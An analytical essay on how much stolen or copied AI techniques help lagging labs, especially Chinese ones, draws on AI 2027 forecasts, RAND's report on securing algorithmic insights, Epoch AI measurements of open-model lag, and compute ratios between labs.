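He assumes that about 1,000 people at the leading American company had access to such secrets in late 2024 and that 2,000 will by the end of 2026. He also assumes that 0.5 percent of them are leaking to China at first and 1 percent later, so the number of leakers rises from 5 to 20. The starting rate roughly matches the share of spies among the most important staff of the Manhattan Project. In the story, Chinese intelligence keeps up with OpenBrain's secrets for years before it steals any weights.

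Dean doesn't estimate how much these secrets alone speed up DeepCent. The closest figures are his forecasts of how many times faster each company's own AI makes its research on algorithms. In the story, China steals the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model, in February 2027.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's research speed-up | DeepCent's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
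| April 2027 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| December 2027 | 1,000 | 200 | 5 |

In *AI 2027*, DeepCent stays about six months behind OpenBrain until it steals the weights, even though its spies supply secrets the whole time. The weights close the gap for a few months, and then it opens again. By August, DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, which the scenario attributes mainly to its shortage of compute. Russia's spies also steal secrets routinely, but these "aren't very useful" because Russia has no serious AGI project.

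### The assumption about pooled chips

DeepCent's position depends mostly on an assumption about chips. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that China will keep about 12 percent of the world's AI compute and combine it in one national project, and that the two or three largest American users will each have 15 to 20 percent by the end of 2027. In a footnote about February 2027, *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain twice as much compute as DeepCent.

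With a gap that small, it hardly matters whether the gain changes with scale. Before AI speeds up research, effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year, if Dean's 3.4-fold yearly growth in the leading company's chips combines with Ho and colleagues' threefold progress in techniques. Suppose DeepCent steals every technique. If the gain is constant, a 2:1 gap amounts to a little under four months. If the gain doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, the gap is about 2.5:1, or a little under five months. The story's six months are longer than either estimate, which allows for theft that misses some secrets and for China's older, less uniform chips.

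Without the pooling, the gap would be much wider. *Why America Wins*, a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts DeepSeek at barely 1 percent of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI at 5 to 10 percent. At those shares, DeepSeek would be 8 to 12 months behind even if it had every technique and the techniques gave the same gain at any amount of compute. If the gain instead doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, the lag at the 10:1 end of that range would grow from 12 months to about 15. In 2026, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI were still training separate models, so the forecast pooling has not happened so far.

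The follow-up also explains why the scenario gives so little weight to secrets. Companies in both countries learn each other's techniques by hiring researchers, reading papers and using rival models, so neither country can get far ahead in algorithms. The remaining advantage is compute, which companies also need to test new ideas. In the group's model, a thousand times as much research talent speeds up progress only 25-fold, because the supply of chips still limits experiments.

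That result is close to what Forethought's formula for research gives when ρ is just below zero. Under the same formula, DeepCent's compute deficit hurts it more as AI takes over the research. With as many human researchers as OpenBrain and half the compute, DeepCent would progress at about 70 percent of OpenBrain's pace. Once the researchers are AI models running on the same chips, DeepCent also has half as many researchers, though the stolen model makes them as good as OpenBrain's, and its pace drops to 50 percent, the figure in the story.

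The story and the follow-up differ somewhat on algorithms. In the story, China steals constantly but is still falling behind by mid-2026 because its models are weaker. In the follow-up, leaks keep the gap in algorithms small. Both could be right if spies get only a fraction of what matters each month, but Dean doesn't say how large a fraction he expects.

The AI Futures Project expects China to be able to make significant numbers of its own chips by the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre. If AI takes that long to start automating its own research, the group agrees that China would be in a strong position.

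### RAND's conditional answer

In July 2026 RAND, an American research organization, published its assessment, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues). The report defines insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The definition includes ways of cleaning training data but excludes the data itself and model weights.

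They argue that some insights are in some respects more valuable than any single model. Someone who steals weights can use them immediately, but gets only that model. Someone who steals a better training method can use it for every later model and adapt it to different chips. Even an important insight can be easy to steal, because it can be very compact. The idea behind the Transformer could leak in an overheard phone call.

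This advantage only helps a thief who has enough compute, data and engineers to use the insight. A thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped, or use it to improve one capability. *AI 2027* leaves out resale, and Russia's stolen secrets go to waste. If Russia sold them to DeepCent, its spies would matter even though Russia has no large AI project.

One of RAND's examples is training on human feedback, which makes models follow instructions better. A thief who learned the method before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The example does not account for model size. If Epoch AI is right that the method needs a model larger than GPT-2, a small lab might have had to wait years to benefit from it.

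Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list two properties that affect an insight's value to a thief. Transferability is how easily the insight carries over to other types of models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays useful before others discover it or something better replaces it. They treat compute as something a thief either has enough of or doesn't, and leave out how the gain changes with the size of the run. The Chinchilla rule, for example, applies to almost any language model but was worth nothing to a lab with small runs.

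Their point about narrow capabilities holds up better. They emphasize techniques that developers apply after pretraining or when the model is answering users. These are cheap, so a small team could use them to strengthen an open-weight model without paying for a large training run. The team might reach one dangerous capability while staying far behind the leading labs in everything else.

The report draws on a May 2025 workshop in San Francisco, follow-up interviews and a literature review. Twenty security and AI experts took part, ten of them in person. The workshop's questions were what counts as an insight, who could steal one and which defenses would help. None of them was about how much a thief would gain, so the argument about value comes from the researchers, not the experts.

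The researchers "do not attempt to assess or quantify the impact" of stealing particular insights. They note that some forecasting studies have tried, and cite Dean's, which estimates the effect of AI on each company's research but gives no separate number for stolen techniques.

RAND uses a general figure, Ho and colleagues' threefold yearly progress, and says that theft could save an adversary years. That is a fair estimate for a thief near the frontier. Forethought found that progress was about half as fast for a developer stuck at small scale, so each year of stolen techniques would be worth less to that developer.

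Its main example of insights making up for a shortage of chips is DeepSeek, which it describes as using an order of magnitude less compute and money than American competitors. But most of that saving came from mixture of experts, a technique that was already public, so the example provides little evidence about the value of a theft.

### No measured gain from a known theft

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. According to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, American prosecutors accused him of stealing more than 1,000 confidential files between May 2022 and May 2023 while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. One had offered to make him chief technology officer, and the other was his own startup, which focused on training large AI models. Ding pleaded not guilty, and his trial began in January 2026.

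The files reportedly described Google's own AI chips, its systems built on graphics chips, and the software that links thousands of chips into a supercomputer for training. A lab with a few hundred chips would have little use for that software, and the chip designs would help only a company that could get similar chips made. Ding told a talent program in Shanghai that his company's product would help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. The Cipher Brief doesn't mention any model that either company trained with the files or give any measure of what the companies gained. Aschenbrenner mentions the case as a warning, also without estimating the benefit.

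Measuring how much a theft helped the recipient would be hard even after a conviction. Prosecutors have to show that someone took a secret, but they don't have to measure how much it improved the recipient's models. The recipient has good reason to hide its results, and an outsider would need to know how well the recipient's models would have performed without the stolen material.

The closest substitutes for stolen techniques are recipes that their owners published, such as DeepSeek's, which helped Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI but did little for several small teams. A thief might also get details that published recipes leave out, but nobody has shown publicly how much those details are worth.

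## The gap in practice: Chinese, open-weight and late-starting labs since 2023

Nobody has measured how much a stolen technique helped the lab that took it, but anyone can compare the leaders' models with those of the Chinese, open-weight and late-starting labs that follow them. Since 2023, techniques have reached these followers through papers, published models, new hires and distillation, and perhaps through spies. If compute didn't matter, the followers would have caught up by now. If labs differed only in compute, one with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by about 12 months, assuming that effective compute at the frontier grows about tenfold a year. In practice the followers trail by three to ten months, depending on the date and the test.

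### Measuring the lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

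Four months is a lenient figure, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if chance could explain its lower score. If it has to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI also thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and leading labs don't always release their best models.

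Private tests do show a longer lag. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For each benchmark, it sets a series of scores and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each one. Open models were recently 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones. The lag was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Counting only Chinese open models gives almost the same result from mid-2024 onwards.

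The private figure could be too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and faulty set-ups at those companies can lower the models' scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which may have raised the closed models' scores.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found the same contrast in a single model. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was about two months behind the American leaders on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI put the lag at about eight months on its own tests. V4 scored 97 percent on competition mathematics problems, compared with 100 for GPT-5.5, and 44 percent on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5. The US government has a stake in the answer, but CAISI fixed its tests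 before it saw the results.

Open models' lag in hacking skills got shorter for a while. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open models with closed ones on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. On the short tasks, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 roughly matched closed models released four months earlier, and on the network attacks it roughly matched one released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI warns that the result is weak evidence of how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps it had seen. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate index of cyber skills.

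Some news reports give a much smaller gap because they measure it in percent. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 percent. A gap in percent depends heavily on how hard the test is. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes a Bloomberg Businessweek test in which seven American and Chinese models built an online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, so the test could not show which model was better. But the job cost $11.91 with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

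Followers have reached capabilities that people pay for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth, whereas almost nobody used R1 for valuable work. But the leaders have also improved. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 47.

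### How much compute separates them

Anthropic spends ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, and Epoch AI found an even wider gap for OpenAI. Single training runs differ by a similar amount. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2 used about a sixteenth as much training compute as GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative.

Estimates for whole countries vary more. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about 3:1. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which would narrow the gap, and it treats all chips as equal, although American ones are faster. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from late 2026, gives a ratio of roughly 16:1 in computing power and puts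 China's best models six and a half months behind.

The compute ratio between labs is a better guide to the lag than the ratio between countries, because no Chinese lab has all of the country's chips. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 2:1, and an eight-month lag to nearly 5:1. Labs with about a tenth of the leader's chips therefore perform as if they had between a fifth and a half of them. If the assumed growth rate is right, copying has narrowed the gap by a factor of two to five.

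Epoch AI suggests the lag has stayed fairly steady because the overall gap in compute probably hasn't changed much, though the gap between the largest training runs has grown somewhat. Epoch AI admits this is a weak guess, because labs disclose little about their total compute and the best models don't always come from the largest runs.

### Why catching up is faster than leading

Better techniques are usually estimated to cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three or four each year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three separate sources for that figure. MIRI's December 2025 estimate is much higher, at 16 to 60 times a year, partly because it measures catch-up, which is how fast the cost of matching an existing model falls. The MIRI researcher who made the estimate distinguishes this from frontier progress, which is how fast better methods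 improve the best models.

To measure catch-up, the researcher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of a series of scores, the researcher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. For example, 22 models reached a score of 40 between January and September 2025, and six of them set a record for the least compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16.5 a year.

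The estimated yearly fall in compute ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold depending on the score, with a median of 16-fold. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was 57-fold, which the researcher rounded to 60. As a check, the researcher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute and did better on tests. A 57-fold yearly fall would produce that reduction in about seven months.

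The method has several weaknesses, and most of them push the estimate up:

- **Wasteful first models.** xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to score 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about a week later with far less compute. Methods didn't improve that much in a week. In a discussion below the post, a critic blamed the high estimate on Grok 3 and on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, another model that used a lot of compute for its quality. The researcher removed both, and the average fell only from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16.
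- **Selection of the cheapest.** A model whose compute someone has underestimated looks like a record-holder and pulls the line down. Mistakes about a couple of models had pushed an early version of the estimate to around 200 times a year.
- **Missing models.** The data leave out closed models without good compute estimates. OpenAI's o1 probably reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less compute, and including it would make the fall look slower.
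- **Distillation.** A student's training compute doesn't include the compute that went into its teacher.
- **Serving compute.** The researcher scored reasoning models at their highest effort. Qwen3-30B-A3B wrote about seven times as many tokens as Qwen2.5-72B to complete the same tests, so some of the saving in training came back as a cost in use.

The researcher defends counting distilled models because existing models will normally help to train new ones. Counting them is right for estimating how soon a rival can reach a dangerous capability, but not for estimating what stolen techniques are worth, because part of the fall then comes from using the leader's models.

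Other evidence suggests a rate towards the lower end of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* made a similar calculation and reported a median of about tenfold a year, with a range from 2 to 400, but described the method as unreliable. Another study, which the MIRI researcher cites as a small reason to lower the estimate, found that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI suspects that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls severalfold a year, and possibly tenfold or more. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up and forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year, not far from the researcher's forecast of 20-fold.

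To turn these rates into a lag, suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and both increase their compute 3.4-fold a year. If the compute needed for an existing capability falls threefold a year, the follower reaches it 12 months after the leader. If it falls 16-fold, the follower needs about seven months, and if it falls 60-fold, about five. The measured lags fit the faster rates better, but this support is only partly independent because the estimate is based on record-setting models that include Chinese ones such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

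The researcher thinks catch-up may be faster partly because of distillation and because followers already know that a capability is possible. The leader may have to spend heavily for small improvements, because nobody has yet found a cheaper way to get them.

### Three ways to make up for missing chips

Epoch AI's April 2026 essay on labs with little compute considers three ways they might compete: inventing better techniques than the leaders, copying the leaders' techniques, and training on the outputs of the leaders' models. The essay judges each approach by whether it helps these labs much more than it helps the leaders.

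Inventing better techniques probably fails that test, because the leaders can run more experiments and larger training runs. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Google, both with plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. That history is weaker evidence than it seems, because the original Transformer experiments took very little compute by Barnett's figures, so Google's researchers may have mattered more than its chips.

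Chips also help to attract researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a gap of about two to one after adjusting for prices. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (December 2026), puts Chinese salaries at about an eighth of American ones. She adds that Chinese labs struggle to recruit from the United States because researchers with few chips have less freedom to try ideas. Some prominent researchers have returned to China, including Moonshot AI's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. But of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

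Epoch AI thinks copying helps labs with more compute as well as those with less. It mentions a rumor that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1. DeepSeek took four months to release R1. If the rumor is true, the lab with more compute copied faster, though Anthropic's researchers may already have been closer to the idea. One study Epoch AI looked at found that a company's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when companies with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Market value isn't directly comparable, but an effect of that size is unlikely to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

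Only distillation passes the test, because the severalfold saving Epoch AI estimates for it roughly matches the factor of two to five by which the followers outperform what their chip counts would predict. This doesn't prove distillation is the cause, since unusually good engineering at DeepSeek or Moonshot would have the same effect. Epoch AI concludes that labs with a tenth of the compute probably can't fully compete at the frontier, though a breakthrough as large as reasoning models could change that.

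It also expects the leaders' advantage to grow once AI does much of the research, as OpenBrain's does in *AI 2027*.

### Plenty of chips, weaker recipes

Unlike DeepSeek, Meta and xAI have had plenty of compute but have trailed labs with better techniques. They are two of five American labs that together had 2.2 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2024, according to CSIS. Meta took more than a year to match GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on a set of machine-learning problems. Meta's largest Llama 4 model did so poorly that the company reportedly discussed abandoning it.

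The table uses Epoch AI's scores and compute estimates. The scores have wide error bars, typically from about 3 points below to 8 points above.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute, FLOP | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
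| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | No estimate | 157.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu AI | April 2026 | No estimate | 149.9 |
| Muse Spark | Meta | April 2026 | No estimate | 155.1 |

xAI reached the frontier by spending more. Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, the company's best reasoning model a few months earlier, and slightly below GPT-5, but it took nearly eight times as much compute as GPT-5. Epoch AI considers Grok 3 and Grok 4 inefficient for their size. Some of the difference may come from what the estimates include. xAI used an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning on Grok 4, which compute estimates often leave out for other models, and GPT-5 may have benefited from OpenAI's work on the larger GPT-4.5.

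Five months after Grok 4, DeepSeek got within a point of it using less than 1 percent of the compute. A lab like DeepSeek already gets a great deal out of its chips, so a stolen recipe would add less. xAI had both more to learn and more chips to use it on. If each had copied GPT-5's recipe in the summer of 2025, and the recipe worked equally well at any scale, xAI could have trained a model with nearly eight times GPT-5's effective compute, which would have put it in the lead. DeepSeek, training at V3.2's scale, would have had a sixteenth of GPT-5's effective compute.

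Nobody has reported such a theft, but Meta did something similar legally when it hired heavily from other labs to staff its new Meta Superintelligence Labs. On April 7, 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the result of the hiring was still unclear. The next day, a year after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored within 3 points of the best public model and 5 points above GLM-5.1, Zhipu AI's newest model. In November, Ahmed still ranked Meta ahead of the Chinese labs.

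The contrast between Chinese labs and Meta is the best available evidence that know-how is worth more to a lab that already has chips. Chinese labs had been copying and distilling for years and remained about 8 points behind, while Meta nearly caught up in a year. But Meta hasn't disclosed how much compute Muse Spark took, so a larger run could explain part of the improvement. Meta was also rich enough to outbid other labs for researchers, whereas a thief would get the recipe without the people who know how to fix it when something breaks.

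xAI's record shows that chips without the best recipe can still buy a place near the front, at a high price. No lab has shown that a recipe without the chips can do the same for long. DeepSeek came closest with R1, when labs had only begun to spend compute on reinforcement learning.

### Whether chips still decide the race

Barath Harithas of CSIS argues that compute should be the main measure of US-China competition, but that national totals can mislead because China needs only enough chips in one place for one lab to keep up. He thought China could already match xAI's cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis, and perhaps keep pace as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. If current trends continue, he expects a single training run to need millions of chips by 2030, too many for China to supply with a mixture of smuggled, weakened and domestically made chips. He also expects China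 to look for techniques that need less compute, which would make American export controls matter less.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London research institute Chatham House, argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint because smugglers get around the controls and developers can improve models through better algorithms and design, as DeepSeek did. Countries also compete over how quickly they put AI to use, and smaller, cheaper models may be good enough for that. The paper therefore recommends controls at several layers, including limits on training compute, checks on who uses cloud services, and restrictions on what people can ask advanced models to do.

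Smuggling shows that the export controls leak, but also how much Chinese labs want the chips. Epoch AI's test weakens the argument about algorithms, because American labs can use DeepSeek's published methods too. By most general measures, Chinese labs' lag has grown since R1, which would be hard to explain if efficiency had replaced compute.

Chatham House has a stronger case on adoption. Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash use Chinese models, according to El Financiero, and a San Francisco startup called Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Polsia's founder said he would use Anthropic if cost didn't matter. A country can gain a lot from models that are six months old. Whether that counts as winning depends on the goal of the race, and two of Chatham House's three layers would still rely on limiting access to compute.

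For now, people close to the Chinese labs seem more pessimistic than the headlines about a closing gap. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI calls the chief executive of Zhipu AI, said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". Saying so could help his company get more chips or state support, but its later trouble with GLM-5.5 is consistent with his claim. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about the longer term, when China may make far more of its own chips.

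Ahmed reports that the lag could reach nine months as the United States restricts both distillation and the renting of chips abroad. Such a lag wouldn't show which restriction caused it, because labs face both at once. Kyle Chan's distinction between the two offers a partial check. If Chinese labs keep improving existing models but take much longer to release new flagships, the chip shortage is the likelier cause. If updates slow down first, the labs probably depended more on rivals' models than they have admitted.
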